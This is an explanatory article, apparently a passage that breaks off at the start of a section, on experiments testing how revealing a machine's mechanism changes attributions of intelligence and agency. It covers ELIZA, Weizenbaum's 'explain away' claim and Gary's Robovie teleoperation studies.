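# How Learning a Machine's Mechanism Changes the Intelligence and Agency People See in It

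## What these experiments test and how they measure it

People often credit robots and computer programs with intelligence, intentions or feelings. Experiments in psychology and robotics test how this changes when people learn what produces the machine's behaviour. For example, Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults the same four-minute video of Robovie, a humanoid robot, helping a man design a Zen rock garden. Half of them had first read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own, while an experimenter in a hidden room looked after the recording. The other half had read that this experimenter was controlling the robot. Everyone then answered questions about how well Robovie could remember, think and plan.

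Both groups saw the robot do the same things on screen, and each person was randomly assigned a description to read. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. Experiments of this kind keep the machine's behaviour the same, vary what people know about its source, and compare what people then say about the machine. Telling or showing people how a machine produces its behaviour is called a mechanism reveal. What people say in response is an attribution, a judgement that the machine has some property such as intelligence, intention or feeling.

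Small design choices determine what such a comparison can show. Both of Gary's groups read about an experimenter in a hidden room and saw the same photograph of the room, and only the experimenter's job differed. If only one group had read about a hidden person, the thought of someone nearby might have changed that group's ratings. But because both groups received an explanation, a gap between them could mean either that the remote-control story lowered ratings or that "on its own" raised them above what uninformed participants would have given. Telling these apart requires a third group that receives no explanation.

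### What people can learn about a machine

A reveal can show that a person controls the robot. Controlling a robot from a distance is called teleoperation, and it may be open, as when a surgeon works a robotic arm, or hidden. In the Wizard of Oz method, named after the story in which the great wizard turns out to be a man behind a screen, a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous. Most researchers use the method because they want a robot that behaves better than its software allows, not because the secret itself interests them. *Perceived Intelligence in Human–Robot Interaction* (Tusseyeva, Sandygulova and Rubagotti, 2024) reviewed 25 studies, nine of which relied on it. Participants who learn of the operator find out that a person did the thinking and chose the robot's words.

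A scripted robot has no operator in another room. Someone wrote its lines or movements in advance, and the robot plays them back, perhaps on a cue. A human still thought out the behaviour, but did so earlier, knowing nothing about the person now listening.

With an algorithm, the machine works out what to do step by step from the input it receives at that moment. People also wrote the rule, but the choosing happens inside the machine. Explaining the rule can make the machine seem less intelligent or more intelligent, because the rule may be simpler than the behaviour suggested or much more ingenious.

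The last kind of reveal explains the basic operation of a trained model, usually a language model, which is a program that produces text. Roughly, the program takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers that govern the computation came from training on an enormous amount of text, and no programmer set them by hand. This explanation is accurate, but it covers only the form of the computation and leaves out what the training put into it. Someone who understands it perfectly therefore still can't work out what the program will answer next, whereas someone who has read a robot's script can work out what the robot will do.

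One robot may contain several of these at once. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind together with a robot. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, a protocol specified what it would say and do in any situation, and a software algorithm supplied its suggestions for the game. A truthful explanation could have mentioned the operator, the protocol or the algorithm, and each would have given participants a different idea of where the thinking happened. The researchers told participants nothing about the robot's abilities because they feared any information would bias them.

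Explaining a machine's mechanism differs from capacity denial, which means telling people outright that a machine lacks feelings, thought or self-awareness. The explanation "a person next door chooses its words" leaves readers to decide what follows for the robot's mind, while the denial "this robot cannot think" tells them. If ratings of thinking drop after a denial, people may have changed their minds or may simply be repeating what they just read. Many everyday explanations mix the two, as in "it only predicts the next word and understands nothing", and researchers who use such a sentence cannot tell which half changed the ratings.

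Experiments also differ in when they describe the machine. Some, like Gary's, describe it before people see it act, which can steer what they notice from the start. Others reveal the information after people have formed an impression, to see whether that impression changes. A later reveal lets a researcher question the same person before and after, which picks up smaller changes than comparing different people does. But the second rating might have changed anyway. The review by Tusseyeva and colleagues is entirely about such shifts, between what people expect of a robot and what they think after meeting it, or from one meeting to the next. A before-and-after experiment therefore needs a comparison group that rates the machine twice and learns nothing in between.

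### The design stance and the intentional stance

Much of this research borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. To take the design stance is to rely on what its makers built it to do. A driver who presses the brake pedal expects the car to slow down, as Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, explain, and needs to know nothing about the atoms in the braking system. (A prediction from the atoms would belong to what Dennett calls the physical stance.)

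To take the intentional stance toward something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) retells Dennett's example of a chess computer. The computer's human opponent cannot follow all its calculations, so the best hope of predicting its move is to work out which move would be most sensible, given the rules and the aim of winning.

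People can describe a computer in mental terms without believing that it has a mind. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a Donald Duck cartoon, where the viewer follows Donald's rage at the chipmunks stealing his pancakes without supposing that Donald exists. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that people say a car has a mind of its own even while they understand that real mental states might require something like a brain. Learning a machine's mechanism gives people information they can use to take the design stance, but whether they use it depends partly on whether it helps them predict anything. Dennett thought the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player who has learned how such a program searches for moves may still say "it wants my queen" because that is the quickest way to predict what it will do, and a researcher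 would be wrong to count the remark as belief in a machine mind.

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human characteristics of any kind to something that is not human. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) includes seeing faces in clouds as an example. The intentional stance is narrower because it concerns only mental states.

### Rating a robot's intelligence

The commonest way to measure an attribution is to ask for it. For robots the usual instrument is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, put together from older scales so that laboratories could compare their results. Its perceived intelligence part asks people to rate their impression of the robot from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposites:

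- incompetent / competent
- ignorant / knowledgeable
- irresponsible / responsible
- unintelligent / intelligent
- foolish / sensible

Bartneck, who keeps the official version of the questionnaire online, explains that researchers typically give the items equal weight, so the score is their average. In this literature, perceived intelligence therefore means how competent, knowledgeable and sensible people rate a machine. It does not include feeling, and the questionnaire lists the pair "unconscious / conscious" under anthropomorphism instead.

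People's answers to the five items are reasonably consistent with one another. This consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which should be at least 0.7, and Bartneck and colleagues cite three studies with values between 0.75 and 0.77. But answers can be consistent without measuring intelligence. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an assessment from George Mason University, credits the 2009 paper with a measure of reliability but lists two tests as missing: one of factor structure (whether the items form the intended groups) and one of validity (whether the scale measures what it is meant to measure). Tusseyeva and colleagues report that other researchers found perceived intelligence so closely correlated with likeability, animacy and anthropomorphism that they doubted whether these were distinct concepts. If they aren't, a fall in perceived intelligence after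 a reveal might mostly show that people view the robot less favourably in general.

The word "robot" is also ambiguous in reveal experiments. Some participants who have just learned of a hidden operator may rate the machine and operator together, a combination that did give competent advice, while others may rate only the machine, and both kinds of rating go into the same average.

A score of, say, 3.5 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Bartneck and colleagues tell users never to treat scores as absolute values, because culture, personality and earlier experience with robots all affect them. Comparisons between laboratories are also unreliable. Bartneck (2015) reviewed 18 studies of a single robot model, the NAO, and found that they contradicted one another on how the robot's behaviour and task affect the ratings.

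### Rating agency and experience

Most questions about a machine's mind derive from a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each version of the survey covered one of 18 mental capacities. In a typical comparison, respondents judged whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

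The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to score each character on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities whose scores rise and fall together across the characters, and found two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the capacity to think, remember, plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Gray and colleagues link agency to moral responsibility and experience to moral rights, so it matters in practice whether people see less agency or less experience in a machine after learning how it works.

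Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) gives the exact wording of the items. For memory, people judged which character "is more capable of remembering things", and for planning, which is more capable of "making plans and working toward goal". The experience items have the same form and use "feeling afraid or fearful" for fear and "experiencing physical or emotional pain" for pain. An experiment on a single machine has to turn these comparisons into direct questions. Gary asked "In general, how capable is Robovie of remembering things?" and offered answers from 0 (not at all) to 6 (entirely). Gary's scale used the seven agency capacities and none of the experience ones, so it could not measure a change in how much people thought the robot could feel.

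The two groups overlap. A factor analysis gives each item a loading on each group, which measures how strongly the item belongs to it. Thought has a loading of 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience, while consciousness has 0.69 on agency and 0.71 on experience. These are perhaps the two capacities that people most want to ask about in a machine, and each belongs almost equally to both groups. Weisman and colleagues, in an abstract that Bownds (2017) reprints, call the two-part division premature and propose three components (body, heart and mind), each of which contains some agency and some experience.

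Participants may also mean different things by the same word, a problem that factor analysis doesn't solve. "Memory" can properly mean storage, as in a laptop, or something like a person's recollections, so two participants may both give a robot 6 for memory and mean different things. An explanation of the mechanism could move people from one meaning to the other without changing their ratings. Koban and Banks also distinguish rating a robot's mental capacities from explicitly saying that it has a mind. Items of the kind Gary used collect only the ratings.

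### Choosing between a mechanical and a mental explanation

Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure the intentional stance without asking anyone whether a robot has intentions. They made 34 picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each with three photographs. Below the photographs was a slider with a sentence at either end. One sentence explained the robot's behaviour by a mechanical cause, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other by a mental state, such as curiosity or a desire. In a story about a card game, the two sentences were "iCub was unbalanced for a moment" and "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards". People moved the slider from the middle towards the sentence they found more plausible. Each story was scored from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), and a person's result was their average over all the stories.

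Spatola and colleagues later gave the 34 stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. These form two sets of six, one with the robot among people and one with the robot alone.

Both versions put mechanical and mental explanations at opposite ends of one scale, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. Spatola and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption and that the two kinds of reasoning might not exclude each other. This is a serious limitation for research on reveals. An engineer could say that the program made iCub look at the cards because that helps it win, which is both a mechanical and a purposeful explanation. That answer can only go near the middle of the slider, where it looks the same as "no idea". Some of the mechanical sentences also describe a fault. A participant who has learned that the robot's program ran exactly as planned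 has good reason to reject "unbalanced for a moment", and will then move towards the mental sentence because it is the only alternative.

The sentences have other flaws. Before the first study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated them without the pictures, from 0 for totally mechanistic to 10 for totally mentalistic. The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the team rewrote 15 of the pairs. Cheating is also a moral matter, as Spatola and colleagues note, and a reader may respond to the wrongdoing as much as to the mental state. The test also lacks a human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a person in place of the robot, but participants found it very strange, since people don't explain a person's glance by the calibration of motors. The test can therefore show that one group leans further towards mental explanations than another,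 but not how far either group is from the way it would explain a human being.

### Disbelief and the wish to please

A reveal can only work on people who believe it, so researchers include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants believed what they were told. Some checks establish more than others. Gary asked participants questions about the description and had anyone who answered wrongly read it again. This confirms that they took in the description, but a person can remember the claim that Robovie moves on its own and still think it absurd. In a further experiment, Gary asked how plausible it was that the robot could function without a human operator, which comes closer to measuring belief.

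Without a good check on whether participants believe a reveal, a researcher can't tell a reveal that people disbelieve from one that makes no difference. If half of a group privately doubts that there is a hidden operator, the group's average will move less than it should, and the researcher may conclude that knowing about an operator matters little. Excluding the doubters can bias the comparison, because those who remain may be more trusting than the people in the other group, and the benefit of random assignment is lost. Disbelief is a particular risk when the experimenter is deceiving some of the participants. Gary's two descriptions could not both be true of the same video, and participants learned only at the end how the robot really worked.

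People may also answer as they think the experimenter wants. Bartneck and colleagues warn that respondents fill in questionnaires after the experience and may adjust their answers towards what is socially acceptable. Reveal experiments are more prone to this than most, because a person who reads a paragraph about a remote operator and is soon asked whether the robot can think can easily guess the paragraph's purpose. It is also respectable to say that a machine feels nothing, and a technical explanation may only remind people of that answer. Their ratings would then fall even though their impression of the machine had not changed.

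Researchers can make it harder for participants to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Bartneck and colleagues recommend adding dummy items, such as "optimistic / pessimistic", to mask the purpose of the questionnaire. Giving each person only one of the descriptions, as Gary did, hides the contrast that interests the experimenter. Researchers can also observe behaviour. In the Mastermind study by Bartneck and colleagues, participants had to turn a dial to switch the robot off after the game while it begged them not to, and the researchers were interested in how long they hesitated. Hesitation is harder to adjust to an experimenter's wishes than a rating on a five-point scale, but it is also harder to interpret, since a person may pause out of pity, curiosity about what the robot will say next, or embarrassment at being filmed.

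## ELIZA and the claim that explanation dissolves the illusion

The idea that people stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they know how it works is older than the experiments that test it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the idea its best-known form in *ELIZA* (1966). The paper describes his program of the same name, which held typed conversations in English. He explained the program to lower his readers' opinion of it, but he also told stories of people who confided in it even though they knew it was a program.

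### How ELIZA composed a reply

The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the computer typed its answer on the same typewriter. A script determined what ELIZA could talk about by listing words to look for and replies to build from them. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking.

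Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* also includes the complete DOCTOR script, so anyone can trace how the program produced its replies. The program scans a sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has a rank, zero by default, and the highest-ranking one determines the reply. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a young woman types "You are like my father in some ways." The words "you" and "are" have rank 0, "my" has rank 2 and "like" has rank 10, so the program responds to "like" with a question about what resemblance she sees, and doesn't mention her father. "Computer" has the highest rank in the script, 50, so any mention of computers brings a reply such as "Do computers worry you".

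The program also swaps pronouns as it reads. "My" becomes "your", "me" and "I" become "you", and "you" becomes "I". It does this word by word, without regard to grammar, so "You are very helpful" briefly becomes "I are very helpful".

Each keyword has its own list of decomposition rules, which are patterns that cut a sentence into numbered parts. The program tries them in order until one fits. A reassembly rule then builds the reply from some of those parts and a stock phrase.

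The woman's sentence "My mother takes care of me" goes through all of these steps. Its only keyword with rules for a reply is "my", and the swaps turn it into "your mother takes care of you". The first pattern for "my" requires "your" and, somewhere after it, a word that the script labels as a family member. The sentence fits, and the pattern cuts it into five parts:

1. everything before "your" (here, nothing)
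2. "your"
3. everything between "your" and the family word (again nothing)
4. "mother"
5. "takes care of you"

The script has four reassembly rules for this pattern and uses them in rotation. The woman's previous sentence had triggered the first, "Tell me more about your family". The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so ELIZA types "Who else in your family takes care of you". The reply sounds like a therapist wondering who looks after the patient, but the same rule would have turned "My mother collects stamps" into "Who else in your family collects stamps". The woman's next two sentences about "my father" trigger the third and fourth rules.

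When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually falls back on a generic remark such as "Please go on", but it can also return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy for later. Near the start, the woman types "my boyfriend made me come here". At the end she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The reply reads like a therapist's insight, but the program has only retrieved the oldest sentence in its store.

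Engineers who got the recovered source code running in December 2024 reproduced the published conversations almost exactly, so ELIZA's replies are genuine, but the woman's lines are less certain. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared her lines with records in the MIT archives and found signs that someone had tidied them before publication. In a version from March 1965, she hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear.

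### The claim of 1966

Weizenbaum opened his paper on ELIZA with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away", which he thought applied nowhere better than in programming, especially artificial intelligence. He wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once an observer understands a program's inner workings, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer sees "a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to change readers' minds about ELIZA in this way, and added that few programs had ever needed it more.

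This was an observation, not an experiment. Weizenbaum did not ask readers what they thought of ELIZA before and after his explanation. His observer is imaginary and must be something of a programmer, since few other people in 1966 could have thought "I could have written that". Later retellings also tend to omit his condition that the observer must understand how the program works, not merely know that it is a program.

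Weizenbaum had held a version of this view for some years. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum published an article in 1962 about a program that played five-in-a-row and seemed cleverer than it was. In it he quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who held that an activity will seem intelligent to an observer who can't understand how it produces its results. Weizenbaum proposed measuring a programmer's success at fooling observers by multiplying the percentage fooled by the time they take to catch on. He later said that the article had established him as a "charlatan or con man", though one who explained the trick so well that anybody could have written the program.

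Alan Turing had made a similar point in a 1948 report quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). He wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. ELIZA meets both conditions. Someone with the script who keeps track of the rotation can predict most replies word for word. If explaining a program ever lowers people's opinion of it, ELIZA should be one of the programs where this is easiest to see.

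Weizenbaum's own explanation would nevertheless have been a poor test of whether learning the mechanism dissolves the illusion, because it combined a description of ELIZA's procedures with claims that the program understood little. He told readers that ELIZA maintained an "illusion of understanding" and that one of its main objectives so far had been to conceal how little it understood. He also argued that the real test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and ELIZA discards most of its input. Either the description or the claims could have made a reader think less of ELIZA.

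He also admitted that the script contained a little knowledge about people. If someone types "Everybody hates me", ELIZA responds with a question about whether they can think of anyone in particular. Weizenbaum wrote that rule, which the program applies mechanically, because people who say "everybody" usually have a specific person in mind.

A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) gave a fully explained program more credit. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* describes a new ELIZA that could calculate. When a user says that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area, the program asks whether it may treat the ball as a circle. The user says no, so it asks about a sphere instead and then works out the answer. In another conversation, it quizzes a student on how to synchronise two distant clocks. Weizenbaum argued that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and finally solves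 our problem, and that by this standard such programs "understood what they were being told". He knew exactly how they worked, so for him, at least, knowing the mechanism did not rule out crediting a program with understanding on the basis of what it could do.

### Users who knew that ELIZA was a program

The same paper contains the first version of the story most often used against Weizenbaum's claim. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," Weizenbaum wrote, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He retold the story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, writing that she had watched him for "many months" and "therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program".

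His interpretation changed more than the story did. In 1967 he took the request as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion. By 1976 he was alarmed, and wrote that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The story fits the 1966 claim better than it first appears to, because in both versions the secretary knows that ELIZA is a program, but no one explains the keywords and templates to her. The words "therefore surely" in the later version suggest that Weizenbaum was inferring what she knew from the fact that she had watched him. Watching someone write a program for months teaches an onlooker very little about how it works unless she can read the code.

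Her request also doesn't reveal what she believed about ELIZA. She was typing in front of her employer, and people prefer to write diaries alone too. Knowing that no one is listening may make it easier to confide. The introduction to McCorduck's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, a memoir of early AI research at Stanford, mentions research in which people told computers more about their health than they told their doctors, because they didn't feel judged. In a 2019 podcast, Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam said she thought her father had treated the story as evidence of the secretary's stupidity and had missed that the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings.

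The instructions for using DOCTOR make all such stories harder to interpret. According to Weizenbaum, new users were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never step out of the role. Someone who typed emotional sentences may have been following these instructions. Weizenbaum also noticed that the replies quickly got worse when users left the role, so the people who played along got the program's best replies.

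Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some other users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. They did not accept even this basic fact, so their behaviour is not evidence of how an explanation affects someone who accepts it. In a 1972 interview, he also recalled psychiatrists who became "instant converts" and pressed him to develop the program for their patients. They knew that ELIZA was a program, but they may have wanted it as a useful tool without believing that it understood anybody.

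IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* comes closest to a direct counterexample to the 1966 claim. It reports that users still felt intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. But people can keep that feeling after they stop thinking the program is intelligent. Reactions also varied. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, Weizenbaum's daughters were not fooled and tried to trip the program up, while other users refused to let anyone record their conversations.

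### The ELIZA effect and the users who protected it

Writers later named the phenomenon the ELIZA effect, after the program. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, a computer has put together. His simplest example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, used it more broadly, for the tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. As Berry and Ciston quote her, very small amounts of interactivity lead us to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object". Philosophers and computer scientists now apply the term to ChatGPT, as in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026).

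Both definitions assume that the user is mistaken. Whether someone reads too much understanding into a program depends on how much it has, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on how the program works. Hofstadter called the effect "ineradicable" in the title of his essay on it, whereas Weizenbaum had thought in 1966 that a plain explanation would remove it.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* contrasts the ELIZA effect with an opposite tendency, the "AI effect", in which people assume that a task requires intelligence, then change their minds once a machine can do it. Weizenbaum's observer similarly moves a program to the shelf for curios, but he does so because he has understood the program.

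In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle described how people she observed used their knowledge of ELIZA. Some made an all-out effort to work out the program's structure so that they could trick it and expose it as a "mere machine". Many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse the program and make it talk nonsense. Turkle thought they wanted to preserve the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them.

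These users had to know something about the program's limits to steer around them. Their partial knowledge helped them keep a convincing conversation going, the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge simply dissolved the illusion. They may not have believed that ELIZA understood them, though. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, compares long sessions with ELIZA to fiction. In his account, users are playing, whether they provoke the program into saying ridiculous things or help it stay coherent.

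Turkle's observations don't show how common each reaction is or what caused it. People who like the program may avoid confusing it, and people who enjoy taking things apart may seek out its rules. If so, their reactions would differ because of temperament rather than how much they had learned about ELIZA.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged ELIZA, or a close copy, before and after an explanation of its rules, with a control group that received no explanation. Weizenbaum suggested several experiments in 1966. One would make people believe a human was typing the replies in another room, then degrade the program step by step until they stopped believing it. Another would tell people they were communicating with a machine and find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. Neither includes an explanation of how the program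 works. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) notes that Weizenbaum never used ELIZA for experiments, although some other researchers did.

A 2023 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested a different question, whether people could tell if they were chatting with a human or a machine. ELIZA passed as human more often than GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The old program can therefore still mislead people who don't know what they are talking to. The result doesn't show how people would respond after reading ELIZA's script.

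The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. All participants would talk to ELIZA and rate it. Half would then learn the keyword rules and trace a reply through them, while the other half spent the same time reading about something else. Both groups would rate the program again, then decide whether to keep talking to it, what to tell it and whether to let the experimenter read the conversation.

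The ratings would test the claim that an explanation changes what people say they believe about a machine, for example whether they call it intelligent. Weizenbaum's remark about the two shelves is a claim of this kind. The decisions would test a separate claim, that an explanation changes how people respond to the machine, including how long they talk to it, what they confide and whether they want to be alone with it. The stories about the secretary and Turkle's users concern these responses, so they don't contradict the 1966 claim even if they are entirely true. A company that later sold a version of ELIZA saw no conflict between the two. It included a reprint of Weizenbaum's paper with the program, and in its *ELIZA Manual* it warned buyers that they might decide the program was "simply computer cleverness" but promised that they would find it absorbing regardless.

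## Learning that a person was controlling the robot

Nobody seems to have tested Weizenbaum's claim by explaining ELIZA to its users, but several researchers have run comparable experiments with robots. Most of them told participants that a person was controlling the robot. This is an unusual way to reveal a mechanism, because people learn that the intelligence they noticed belonged to the operator, not that it was an illusion. They can therefore lower their opinion of the robot and still think as highly of what it said.

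### Two descriptions of one video

The most detailed evidence comes from Gary, whose dissertation reports four studies with Robovie. In the second study, adults rated Robovie's agency from 0 to 6 after reading one of two descriptions of the same video. Those who read that Robovie acted on its own gave it an average of 2.95, while those who read that an experimenter controlled its speech, movement and gaze gave it 1.38. The gap appeared on all seven questions, but it was much wider on some than on others.

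| How capable is Robovie of ... | Acts on its own | Experimenter in control | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| making plans and working toward a goal | 3.88 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| remembering things | 4.15 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| thinking | 2.98 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| exercising self-restraint | 2.83 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| conveying thoughts or feelings | 2.85 | 1.53 | 0.75 |
| understanding how others feel | 1.95 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
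| telling right from wrong | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.44 |

The last column divides each gap by the typical spread of ratings among people who read the same description. For thinking, the gap is 2.98 minus 1.27, or 1.71 points. The standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average, were 1.82 and 1.62 in the two groups. Taking the square root of the average of their squares gives a combined value of 1.72. Dividing 1.71 by 1.72 gives 0.99, so the two descriptions produced average ratings about one standard deviation apart.

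Psychologists conventionally call an effect above 0.8 large. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read that Robovie acted on its own will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about three times out of four. With 40 people in each group, this estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations.

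The smallest gaps are on the questions about other people's feelings and about right and wrong. Even the supposedly autonomous robot scored only about 2 on these, so the scores had less room to drop when people knew about the operator. The gap for right and wrong is barely distinguishable from chance.

Participants also rated Matt, the man in the video, and his ratings barely differed between the two groups (5.30 and 5.35 for thinking, for example). Reading about an operator therefore lowered ratings only for the robot, rather than making people harsher judges in general. The robot's ratings still didn't fall to zero, possibly because participants were rating what Robovie could do "in general", and a robot may be able to store information even while someone else is choosing its words.

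Gary's dissertation cites earlier experiments in which describing where a robot's behaviour came from also changed what people attributed to the robot. These include one by Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011) and one by Chernyak and Gary.

### Where the credit went

Gary also asked who deserved credit for the ideas behind the rock garden. Participants rated each candidate separately from 0 (none) to 6 (a lot) and said whose names should appear if the design won an award.

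| | Credit for ideas, robot acts on its own | Credit for ideas, experimenter in control | Name on award, robot acts on its own | Name on award, experimenter in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.05 | 1.33 | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 3.98 | 2.75 | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Matt | 4.38 | 4.40 | 87.5% | 97.5% |

The four averages add up to nearly the same total in the two groups, 12.3 and 12.5, although the ratings were separate and participants could have given the robot less credit without giving anyone else more. Robovie and its programmer together lost about 3 points, and the experimenter gained 3.2. The ratings for overall contribution to the task show the same pattern, with totals of 13.5 and 13.7. Participants seem to have judged that a certain amount of useful work was done and used the description to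 decide who had done it.

When the robot got more credit, so did its programmer. About three quarters of participants put both names on the award or neither. Even people who had read that Robovie acted on its own gave its programmer more credit for the ideas than they gave the robot. They seem to have taken "on its own" to mean that nobody was controlling the robot at that moment, while still seeing its abilities as somebody's work.

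The share of participants who said that the finished design belonged at least partly to the hidden experimenter rose from 2.5% to 42.5%. The share who said it belonged to Robovie was low in both groups and did not change reliably. At least nine in ten people in each group thought that Matt owned the design.

Gary then tested whether the robot lost credit because people saw less agency in it. The method, mediation analysis, divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Agency ratings differed by about 1.6 points between the descriptions. Among people who had read the same description, each additional point of agency was associated with about 0.7 more points of credit for ideas. Multiplying these two numbers gives an effect through agency of roughly 1.1 points, out of a total difference in credit of 1.7. The remaining 0.6 points were not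 statistically significant, which Gary calls full mediation.

The word "full" is a little strong, since a third of the effect remains and that remainder only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Gary also warns that the analysis can't show which judgement came first, because participants made both at the same point in the study. Someone who had decided that the robot deserved no credit may have rated its ability to think lower to be consistent.

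### Speech, movement and gaze

The operator in this experiment controlled the robot's speech, movement around the room and gaze all at once. In the third study, Gary varied them separately. Participants read one of eight descriptions, which differed in whether Robovie or the experimenter controlled each behaviour. Each description had 40 readers, which matches the total of 320 that Gary gives in describing the method. The dissertation's abstract gives 240, which appears to be a mistake because it would fill only six of the eight groups. Gary excluded 17 participants who could not correctly recall at the end who had controlled what, which left 303.

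Whether Robovie controlled its own speech was the only factor that reliably affected its agency ratings. The four groups that read that it chose its own words gave it an average rating of 2.44, and the other four gave it 1.54. (Gary's text reports a smaller gap, 2.11 against 1.78, but the eight group averages and the accompanying statistical test both fit the larger one.) A robot that controlled only its speech scored 2.27, close to the 2.50 of a fully autonomous one. A robot that moved and looked around by itself while the experimenter supplied its words scored 1.86.

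Credit also depended mainly on speech. The hidden experimenter received a rating of 4.81 for ideas after supplying the robot's words and 2.39 otherwise. Movement had a small separate effect, raising Robovie's credit for ideas from 2.48 to 2.90, while gaze had no effect.

Speech may have mattered most here because the robot talked much more than it moved. Gary points out that Robovie and Matt took turns speaking 12 times in the video, while the robot moved for about one second and made eye contact with him three times. Participants who learned that someone else was steering Robovie's body had therefore hardly seen it move. For a robot that carries boxes without talking, learning that someone else controls its movement might well matter more.

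The third study also replicated the original result in new participants, but the effect was smaller. The fully autonomous robot scored 2.50 and the fully controlled one 1.44, a gap of 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.08 in the second study.

Some people didn't believe the description they read, which probably reduced the difference between the two groups. Gary asked whether Robovie could plausibly do its job without a human operator. Of the people who had read that it did everything by itself, 69% said yes, compared with 15% of those who had read that the experimenter controlled everything. Nearly a third of the first group therefore doubted the description.

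### What people still grant a controlled robot

For the fourth study, Gary interviewed 48 adults for about half an hour each. They had read one of the two original descriptions and watched a longer video. Gary asked about intelligence, emotions and free will, which the earlier agency scale had not covered. Gary also asked participants to imagine a woman named Lauren doing Robovie's job, as a human comparison.

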